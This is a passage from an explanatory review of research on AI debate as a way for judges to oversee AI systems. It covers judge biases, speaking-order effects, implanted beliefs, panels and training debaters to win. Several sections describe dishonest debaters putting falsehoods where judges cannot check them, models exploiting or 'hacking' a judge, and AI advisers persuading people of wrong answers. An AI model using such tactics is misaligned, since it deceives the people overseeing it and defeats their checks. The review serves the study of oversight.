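Because the judge's own opinions could affect its verdicts, Carro and colleagues also had the arguments compared directly. GPT-5 read two arguments by the same model on the same question, one in line with the model's belief and one against it, and decided which was better. It tended to prefer the argument against the model's belief, especially for clarity and relevance.

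The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that defending an opposing view can push a model to write a more elaborate argument. That may be right, but if the insincere arguments were better written and still lost, the judge must have been responding to something other than the quality of the writing. Its own opinion of the question is an obvious candidate, and if that opinion affected its decisions, the win rates partly measured which positions the judge already favored.

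The experiment could not have measured a gain in judge accuracy. It found that models choose sides to suit the judge, and that they win more often when they argue for what they believe. The second result is good news only if the models' beliefs are accurate, because a debate that favours sincere arguments would also favour sincere arguments for mistaken beliefs.

### The advantage of speaking second

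Carro and colleagues also compared simultaneous debate, in which both sides write at once, with sequential debate, in which the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. The second speaker therefore has one more opportunity to attack, and also has the last word. The judge significantly favoured the second speaker in sequential debates.

Speaking order has nothing to do with the merits of either side, so its effect on the judge is the clearest harm that can be shown without an answer key. An experimenter who had an answer key could at least test whether speaking last helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. On questions without a settled answer, a side could win more often because it had the better case or only because it had the better speaking position.

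Experimenters can correct for order by running each debate twice, with the speaking order swapped the second time. For example, if debater A wins 40 percent of its debates when it speaks first and 60 percent when it speaks second, its average is 50 percent, so it is as persuasive as its opponent. An experimenter who always let A speak first would wrongly conclude that the opponent was better.

In a simultaneous debate, the finished arguments can be swapped before the judge reads them. That doesn't work in a sequential debate, because the second speaker's text replies to the first speaker's and would make no sense if it came earlier. The debaters have to argue again from the start, which takes roughly twice as much computation. Even with averaging, the supervisor still doesn't have an answer if the judge picks a different side each time.

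### Judges who take sides when people are divided

Another possible standard is neutrality, under which a good judge declines to pick a winner on a question that divides people evenly. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 900 questions on moral dilemmas, personal tastes, social customs, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems, each with two possible answers. One was whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. Where records of people's answers existed, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70 percent had chosen the same side.

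Five models answered these questions in three roles. In one, a model answered directly and could agree, disagree or say that both options were debatable. In another, it judged two short texts written for opposite sides, either scoring each separately or comparing them. In the third, two models debated and another model gave the verdict. The models could choose a neutral answer or a tie in every role, because GPT-4o had often picked a side in an early test when the prompt didn't offer a neutral option.

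All five models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, and much more likely to take a side when they judged or debated. Judges tended to keep their initial opinion, whichever models were debating. If that is typical, debating a question without a settled answer uses a lot of computing power, and the judge usually ends with the opinion they started with.

The early tests with GPT-4o also suggest why judges pick sides. When the researchers replaced the written cases with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", the judge gave both answers very low scores and became extremely neutral. With longer texts, judges paid most attention to how well the cases were reasoned and presented. They seem to have decided which side argued better, which is a reasonable way to choose the winner of a debate, but it is a mistake to use that verdict as an answer to the question.

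Whether any of this counts as harm depends on whether neutrality was the right response. It probably was for questions of taste. It was also right for unsolved problems, such as whether parallel universes exist, where a definite answer would be overconfident. But the benchmark also includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, because websites contradict each other about it. The evidence may still favour one answer, and a neutral judge would then be less accurate than one who chose that answer.

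Like Carro and colleagues, Radharapu and colleagues could not have measured a gain in accuracy. They found a loss of neutrality, and that judges rarely changed their minds. The second finding is ambiguous, because a judge who hears two equally good cases has no reason to change position. Both experiments used model judges, so they don't show how people would respond to the same debates.

### Turning a vague judgement into specific objections

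Debate might still help with open-ended work. In their June 2026 post, Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding work for how good it looks gets riskier as the work gets bigger, because the judge runs out of time and attention to inspect it. A critic could help by showing the judge where to look.

Suppose a judge has to assess a plan for testing whether a new fertiliser raises wheat yields, and has little to go on except a general impression. A critic objects that all the treated plots are on the sunnier side of the field, that with six plots in each group ordinary variation would hide a small difference, and that the question isn't worth the money. The judge can check the first objection against a map and the second with a standard calculation, but the third is as much a matter of opinion as whether the plan is good. The critic has turned part of a vague judgement into claims the judge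 can check, and has separated them from the part that is still a matter of opinion.

The judge would need a substitute for the verified quotations used in the story debates. Bowman suggested links to scientific papers, or code that the judge can run to check whether it does what the debater claims.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the programming problems, where a critic's specific objection led some judges to test a case they would otherwise have missed. But it is easy to decide whether an objection matters in code, because one input that produces the wrong output proves that the program is wrong. A true objection to a research plan may be fatal or trivial, and the judge has to decide which, a step the programming experiments did not test.

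Competitive debate may also be a poor way to get useful objections, because a critic trying to win might press the objection that sounds worst instead of the one that matters most. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that debate gives models an incentive to persuade the judge, which may not always help find the truth. As their title indicates, they favour having the models resolve a disagreement together.

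Experiments also give reasons for doubt. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested judges who read cases from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The judges were right around 77 percent of the time, about the same as after a debate. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the refutations didn't help the judge. If debate's value on open-ended work depends on good objections, a similar failure there would remove most of the benefit.

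Checking only some of the claims may be risky too. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* set an honest debater against a dishonest one on fictional material and varied how much the judge knew about it. It concluded that limited verification can make oversight worse. This could happen if a dishonest debater makes true statements wherever the judge can check and puts the falsehood where the judge can't. Each successful check would then increase the judge's trust in the wrong side. A debater would have plenty of room to do this on a policy question, where the facts are often easier to check than the predictions.

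Objections can also be too complicated for the judge. Michael and colleagues thought that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters might lead to arguments the judge can't follow, which would end in a stalemate. Shorter speeches only partly solve this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a word limit stopped critics from exploiting the judge in mathematics, but also left them less room to explain a subtle error. Explaining why a policy would backfire probably takes more words than pointing to a faulty line of algebra.

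Researchers could test part of the argument without agreeing on what makes a good plan. They could take research plans that specialists consider sound, insert a serious flaw into half of them, and see whether judges find more of the flaws with a critic than without one. The unaltered plans would show how often the critic persuades the judge that there is a flaw when there isn't. The test would have no answer key for how the judge should weigh a plan's real strengths against its real weaknesses.

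## Judges who start with a belief: people and weaker models compared

People who supervise AI systems, unlike judges who have not read a story, will often already have opinions about the subject. They may give too much weight to arguments that support those opinions, which psychologists call confirmation bias. To study this, researchers use claims that have a correct answer but that many people get wrong, so they can count how many judges a debate corrects and how many it misleads.

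### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues tested judges with prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They divided their human judges into people with mainstream beliefs and people with sceptical ones. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the topic. On the COVID-19 claims, the improvement was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for sceptics, even though the sceptics had more need of correction.

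The researchers also gave model judges personas, descriptions of imaginary people whose views the model is supposed to adopt. These judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for models without personas. Rahman and colleagues took this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. However, the judges with personas were about 8 points more accurate than people, so they did not imitate people closely.

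### Unfamiliar science and weak beliefs

Maria Victoria Carro, who led the 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, turned to judges' beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Her team chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements, with one fitting each belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only did exploratory research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement in that pair is that the country banned such flights. No specialist checked the statements.

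Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Neither debater had a text to quote from. In the debate about aircraft, one side pointed to Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that no government can ban something that does not exist in working form.

The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. Each person saw one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose between the two specific statements before and after.

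| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Gave up a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Gave up a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |

Only the debate group improved, and by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028). But it began 10 points lower than the consultancy group, partly because nearly half of its members held the wrong general belief, compared with 40 percent of the consultancy group. A group that starts at 41 percent on two-option questions would rise to about 50 percent by guessing at random.

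The two methods do not clearly differ in final accuracy. A standard test comparing 53 right answers out of 92 with 39 out of 80 gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the changes instead of the final scores gives a p-value of about 0.03, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

The last two rows of the table are more informative because they allow for where each group started. After a debate, 35 percent of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, but only 11 percent of those who had been right did. After a consultancy, the figures were 41 and 44 percent, so a lone consultant was about as likely to talk people out of a right answer as a wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate. Part of debate's advantage may come from length, since debate judges could read up to 600 words of argument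 and consultancy judges only 300. The studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues had kept the lengths equal.

Two more groups read the same kind of debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points before the discussion began, so the main group's 16.3-point gain is the largest of the three. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, with 58 people moving to the right answer and 25 moving away from it. This gain is smaller than the main group's, but the evidence for it is much stronger. The combined final score is still not significantly higher than the consultancy score (p ≈ 0.11), largely because the consultancy group was small.

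Carro's team also asked 89 people about a related statement that their debate had not covered. 58.4 percent answered correctly, compared with 50.6 percent on the original statement before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the 58.4 percent score was not significantly better than guessing.

These results are better evidence about informing people than about changing their convictions, because the researchers deliberately picked unfamiliar topics and the average confidence before a debate was only 58 out of 100. Even so, among people with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, still below chance. The sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' experiment are a better test of firm convictions, and they gained much less.

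### Whether the truth persuades without an opponent

How easily a lone consultant can mislead a listener seems to depend on how sure the listener is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of them with a consultant, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, who argued for an assigned answer. Nobody argued the other side.

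The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant, leaving out those in which its earlier record could have distorted the comparison between true and false answers. The model persuaded people 81 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Almost all of this difference came from people who started out confident. For someone who was 50 percent sure, arguing for the truth made the model about 1 percentage point more successful. For someone who was 90 percent sure, the difference was about 17 points, because people who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answers. Confidence was still a poor guide to who was right, since 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

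This was an exploratory analysis, and the models may have been more persuasive on true answers because they would have given those answers themselves. They also sometimes conceded when they had to defend a falsehood. Excluding those conversations weakened the overall advantage of true answers but slightly strengthened the link with confidence.

True answers seem to have an advantage over false ones only in conversation. When the adviser only stated an answer, participants accepted 25 percent of the true answers they had disagreed with and 32 percent of the false ones. In conversations under the same conditions, the figures were 81 and 48 percent. Having to defend a false answer apparently exposes some of its weaknesses, at least to a listener who knows something about the subject.

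In Carro's consultancies, the judges' average confidence beforehand was 57 out of 100. At that level, Jones and colleagues would predict almost no advantage for the truth, and the consultancies showed almost none. The debate judges were just as unsure, but they gave up wrong answers more than three times as readily as right ones. The questions and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that an opponent helps most when the judge knows too little to resist a lone adviser. Jones and colleagues recommend trying Khan and colleagues' debate format on questions like their own.

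People did not learn to distrust a bad adviser unless they were shown the correct answers. In one experiment, participants never found out which answers were right. On the final question, which they had been unsure about, they accepted the model's answer 89 percent of the time if it had been wrong four times in a row, and 90 percent of the time if it had always been right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 percent. People supervising a system that knows more than they do will often lack this feedback.

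Jones and colleagues also tested human advisers, who persuaded people 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood. In the same experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 78 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 63 percent when it argued for a falsehood. The gap was larger for human advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, experiments with human debaters, such as those with the student debaters, may understate how hard it will be to resist lies told by AI systems.

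### Believing that the model is usually right

A judge with no opinion about the question may still believe that the AI system's judgment is better than their own. Recchia and colleagues studied this bias in settings where the model was right most of the time. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one-turn debates written by the model.

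The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who only chatted with it were right significantly less often, 69 percent of the time. Those who also read the debates were right 73 percent of the time, roughly the accuracy they would have had by accepting every answer the model gave. The debates might have helped more with a longer exchange or a stronger model, but the researchers tested neither.

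The main experiment replaced the debates with online research. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Half the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

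A reanalysis of older data suggests how people working with a model can do well without catching any of its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts for the exam questions and found that conversations leading to a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns compared with 5.6. They think people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This raises the total score because each covers gaps in the other's knowledge. But once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing, and the model's remaining mistakes go unnoticed.

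### Model judges that already know the answer

Carro's team also had eight models judge the same debates, both with and without implanted beliefs. Without implanted beliefs, the models were far more accurate than people before the debates began, probably because the facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
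| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The three small models at the bottom all became less accurate. For two of them, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the arguments. After the debate, Gemma was right 67.7 percent of the time when the argument for the right answer came first, and 27.3 percent when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3 and 42.4 percent. Llama did better than before the debate in the first order and much worse in the second, so its overall decline is weak evidence of whether it found the false arguments convincing.

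Claude Sonnet 4 did not favor the first argument when the researchers tested it with implanted beliefs. Its decline in accuracy after debate may be a real effect or due to chance. Consultancy also significantly lowered its accuracy, from 84.38 to 76.56 percent. The judge's initial accuracy was so high that it had much more room to fall than to rise.

The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* needs some qualification. Many of these models were weaker than the debater in general, but not obviously less informed about these particular questions. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who had read a debate.

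### Beliefs written into a prompt

The researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, to give each model judge either the true or the false general belief about the topic. They asked the judge to respond authentically from that point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, with the human judges from the main debate group for comparison.

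| Judge | Right general belief | Wrong general belief |
|---|---|---|
| People (beliefs they already held) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the belief given in the prompt, though Claude's shifts were too small to be significant. Consultancy moved Claude away from that belief. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent when the belief was right and rose from 11 to 21 percent when it was wrong, as if Claude gave way to the only advocate it heard. In a debate, one side always supports the implanted belief, so the judge can agree with that side.

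Some of these judges may only have been following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right statement 92 percent of the time without a prompt, but only 3.5 percent of the time after a few sentences of instruction. The model presumably still had the correct information and was playing a role, whereas a person who doubts that fusion works doesn't secretly know the correct facts about it. The instructions also remained in the model's context during the debate, so it had to weigh staying in role against being open to evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this conflict may explain part of their mixed results.

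Prompted beliefs were also more uniform and more confident than real ones. Before the debate, 87 percent of the model judges' specific answers matched their general belief, versus 67 percent of people's. People with a wrong general belief averaged 61 out of 100 in confidence before a debate, while the five models in the table ranged from 77 to 96. A person's mistaken idea about supersonic flight is usually vague, and one good fact about Concorde can change it.

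The team also tried changing the models' internal activity, using the three small models. They had each model answer questions as various characters, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying, and measured how its internal activations differed from those in its ordinary answers. This difference gave them a direction, **v**, for each character. They then kept the activations, **h**, from falling below a threshold, τ, in that direction:

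new **h** = **h** − **v** × min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

If the activations already reach the threshold, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If they fall 3 units short, the formula adds 3 units of **v**. Used alone, this method gave Llama and Qwen few false beliefs; they chose the false statement only 34 and 37 percent of the time when their characters should have made them wrong. In Gemma, it also damaged correct knowledge, since judges with a well-informed character did worse than the unaltered model. Combining the method with prompts implanted beliefs more reliably, but debate did not significantly improve any of the small models under any combination.

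### Voting and discussion

A panel can make up for a biased judge if its members make different mistakes. Carro's team tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of the groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both gains from before to after the debate were significant (p = 0.028).

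Most of the final accuracy is what simple arithmetic predicts. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with this probability:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Individual judges in the groups were right about 59 percent of the time after a debate. Putting 0.59 into the formula gives 63 percent, almost exactly the observed result for simple voting. The formula also shows why debate has to come before the vote. If judges are right less than half the time, a majority vote is right even less often than a single judge.

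Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups chatted for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 percent while confidence rose. In another, one person talked with two models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the model panels did not become more accurate either. The researchers implanted the right belief in some members and the wrong one in the others, so that one belief had a majority of one. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, the majority vote was right 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it, which was not a significant gain. Panels of seven did not do significantly better. Copies of a model with the same implanted mistake do not judge independently, so adding more of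 them does not cancel out the mistake.

Requiring these panels to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. The researchers counted the roughly 4 percent of panels that failed to agree as wrong, so the scoring rule may explain much of the drop. But discussion also led judges to conform. Without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. In panels of seven Claude judges, minority members with the right belief gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted the correct answer 8.6 percent of the time.

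Mixed panels, whose judges were drawn at random from five models and given different demographic personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006), and members of the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. It is unclear from this experiment whether the mix of models or the personas made the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were also more likely than Claude to drop an implanted falsehood, so adding them may have helped whether or not the panel was diverse. Panels of seven using only Gemini 2.5 Pro or only GPT-4o would test this.

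### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Researchers like to use model judges because they can collect many more verdicts from models than from people. Carro's team collected more than 75,000 from models and 507 from people. Models were a reasonably good substitute for human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where neither kind of judge had read the story and debate helped both equally.

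On Carro's topics, the unprompted models started out more accurate than people and mostly had little to learn. The result then depended on which model was the judge. A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate helps, while one who used only Claude Sonnet 4 would have suspected that it does harm. Prompting the models to hold beliefs lowered their starting accuracy to the human level, but some then held on to their mistakes more firmly than people did. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judges with personas were more accurate than people.

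Model judges are also a misleading guide to human confidence. Among people who had read debates, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all their verdicts. It would therefore make sense to set the less confident verdicts aside, as with Khan and colleagues' human judges. Claude judges with a wrong implanted belief were more confident when they agreed with it, and so less confident when they were right. The same rule would discard their correct verdicts first.

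A model could still serve as the actual supervisor, where it has to be accurate and hard to fool but need not react as a person would. A model used to predict how people will respond to a debate should match their average accuracy and also give up right and wrong answers about as often as they do. Questions about events after a model's training might make a better test than implanted beliefs, because the model would not know the answers, instead of acting as if it didn't. Researchers could then show people a sample of the same debates and check whether they and the model change their answers at the same points.

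## Whether accuracy rises when debaters are trained to win

Most of the debaters so far were existing models following a prompt, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts. Anthropic's 2023 runs with Claude 2 did train a debater, but the judge was learning too. Later experimenters kept the judge fixed during training, so any change in accuracy came from the debaters.

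### Self-play and the two kinds of accuracy

In self-play, a model improves by competing against a copy of itself. After each verdict, training makes the model more likely to give speeches like the winner's and less likely to give speeches like the loser's. A model that gets better at attacking therefore faces a better attacker the next time it defends. Here, self-play means training only the debaters, though Anthropic (2023) used the term for a scheme in which the judge trains at the same time.

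*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains that developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The accuracy of that answer therefore matters more than the judge's accuracy, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge is far too harsh. It gives correct solutions a 30 percent chance of being right and incorrect ones a 10 percent chance, so it rejects everything. If the model solves 60 of 100 problems, the judge is right about only the 40 failures. But many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reward each attempt relative to the others:

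advantage = reward − average reward for attempts at the same problem

If half of the attempts are correct, and correct attempts receive a reward of 0.3 and incorrect ones 0.1, the average reward is 0.2. Correct attempts then have an advantage of +0.1 and incorrect ones −0.1, the same as if a more generous judge had given correct attempts 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.7. The model learns to solve more problems. When answer accuracy has risen from 60 to 80 percent, judge accuracy has fallen from 40 to 20 percent.

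Training against an accurate judge can still make a model's answers worse. A judge may classify 95 of 100 solutions correctly but give its highest scores to the five wrong ones it accepts. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the model will learn to produce more solutions like those five. Conversely, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied debate training in 2026, notes that answers can improve without any rise in judge accuracy, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average.

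### Training debaters on hidden stories

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University trained debaters on the QuALITY stories and reported the results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, adapted to read a whole story. It argued for an assigned answer over two turns, with both sides writing simultaneously. Because the researchers assigned the answers, they could measure the judge's accuracy but not how often the debater would choose the correct answer itself.

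The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Without further training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, although consultants were right only half the time, and its stated confidence was unreliable. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on verdicts by the human judges in the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The judge never trained on the new debaters' speeches, and the debaters' rewards did not depend on the answer key.

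The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then trained by self-play with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. To produce the pairs, the researchers picked one side of a debate and sampled two speeches at each of that side's turns. They continued the debate from each speech, so a two-turn debate branched into four endings. A speech's score, *r*, was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the endings that followed.

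Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by turning the two scores into a target:

target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the judge's average confidence is 0.70 after the first speech and 0.50 after the second, the target for the model's preference for the first speech is 0.80. If the scores are 0.52 and 0.50, the target is only 0.53. Training adjusts how likely the model is to write each speech, relative to how likely it was at the start, until the model's preference is close to the target. A speech that clearly changes the judge's mind therefore influences training much more than one that wins by a small margin. Training ran for two iterations, each of which added 7,512 pairs of speeches about 1,252 questions.

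The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 percent before self-play to 67 percent after. On 433 questions from outside the training set, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the untrained ones (p < 10⁻⁶). Four points is about 17 questions, so a p-value this small presumably comes from many debates on the same questions. That makes it weaker evidence that the gain would hold for other stories.

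The researchers trained consultants in the same way. After this training, the judge sided with the consultants about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but became no more accurate.

Training also changed the speeches of debaters and consultants differently. Fully trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted 70 percent fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned what convinced the original judge in particular.

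More quotation mainly helps a judge who hasn't read the text, and the experiment included no task in which the judge could see everything.

### The same trend without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in three forms. In the plain form, the judge hears one consultant. In the second, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In the third, called double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. These are averages over all stages of training:

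| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, scored separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters | 77% |

The judge is 9 points more accurate with debate than with a lone consultant, and still 7 points more accurate when the debaters don't respond to each other. Most of the benefit therefore comes from hearing a case for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutations changed the judge's decisions.

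They suggest instead that having an opponent during training mattered. A confident claim without evidence may impress a judge who hears only one side, but it looks weak beside a claim with a good quotation. Debaters would then gain less from unsupported claims than consultants do, which would explain why debaters learned to quote more and consultants less.

An earlier progress report by the same researchers gives a reason for caution. NYU's Alignment Research Group had tested one-turn debates between 16 debaters of varying skill, created by running four models based on Llama 2 and Mixtral, one of them trained with DPO, at four levels of best-of-N sampling. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilful. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38), and it rose with skill in almost the same way in both. The researchers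 concluded that interaction between the debaters was not causing the trend.

That is unsurprising in one-turn debates, where the debaters can't reply to each other. The researchers thought debate would prove useful in longer exchanges, and the later experiment added a second turn. It found an upward trend for debate but not for consultancy. However, judges were no more accurate with two turns than with one, so the replies probably don't explain the difference.

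The two experiments also varied debaters' skill in different ways. In the progress report, most of the variation came from using larger models, more example debates or more sampling, and better models may argue more usefully in any format. The later experiment compared stages in the training of a single model, which tests more directly how rewarding wins affects a debater.

Improving the judge helped about as much as improving the debaters. In the progress report, fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts raised its accuracy on debates from 69 to 74 percent. Before fine-tuning, adding superficial phrases to the dishonest side's speeches had raised the judge's error rate by 10 points, and fine-tuning removed this weakness.

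### A search tree in place of training

When a model chooses its own answer, researchers can measure answer accuracy directly. Arcadia Alignment did this without training any model, using nested best-of-N sampling, which selects among many answers by how well each survives criticism.

In a small invented tree, a model writes two solutions to a problem, one wrong (A) and one right (B). A critic writes two critiques of each solution. The judge then estimates the probability that each solution is correct, once without a critique and once with each critique.

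| Solution | No critique | First critique | Second critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B (right) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Without a critic, A has the higher score. To simulate optimization, the procedure draws *n* solutions from a pool of *N* and keeps the one with the best score. The same solution can come up more than once. If a solution has rank *k*, counting from the worst, the probability of selecting it is:

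probability = (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With two draws, with replacement, from a pool of two solutions, the one the judge scores higher is selected three times out of four. Here the judge prefers the wrong solution, so selecting by its score lowers answer accuracy to 25 percent, from the 50 percent that random choice would give.

An unoptimized critic picks one of its critiques at random. The average score is then 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so B moves to the top and answer accuracy is 75 percent. An optimized critic makes two draws and keeps the critique that lowers the judge's score most. It uses the more damaging critique three times out of four:

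score for A = ¾ × 0.20 + ¼ × 0.70 = 0.325

score for B = ¾ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.60 = 0.525

The gap between the solutions doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, but B was already ranked first, so answer accuracy stays at 75 percent. Optimizing the critic affects accuracy only if it changes the ranking. It could also lower accuracy, for example if the correct solution received one persuasive but mistaken critique.

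The real trees had 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 responses and cost roughly $500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the speeches in the main test, with its hidden reasoning switched off to save money. The critic had to argue that every solution was wrong. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

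### What a critic adds, and what optimizing it adds

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. They were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F. The model had to prove the theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof.

| Task | Selecting by the judge alone | With a critic | With a critic and a rebuttal |
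|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Answer accuracy fell as the judge's approval rose | Removed this effect | More accurate still |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Answer accuracy rose by about 20 points | More accurate | More accurate still |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge hacking | More accurate | Less accurate |

On the programming problems, the solutions that the judge rated highest on its own were correct less often than the others. Adding a critic reversed this. But optimizing the critic to choose its most damaging objection made no measurable difference to answer accuracy on any of the three tasks, and neither did optimizing the rebuttals.

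Because the extra rounds also gave the models more text to work with, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but longer thinking helped more on miniF2F. Rebuttals on miniF2F also raised the judge's approval while lowering accuracy, as would happen if the proposer talked the judge out of valid objections.

The critic may help on code partly because the judge was limited to one-word verdicts. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before deciding, answer accuracy rose without a critic, and the other results changed little. The critic was making up for some thinking the judge could have done itself.

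Optimizing the critic showed no effect on average, but the results varied by question. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting stronger critiques helped because they were more likely to contain a specific case where the program failed. On one question, none of the critiques contained such a case, and selection favoured critiques that only sounded damaging.

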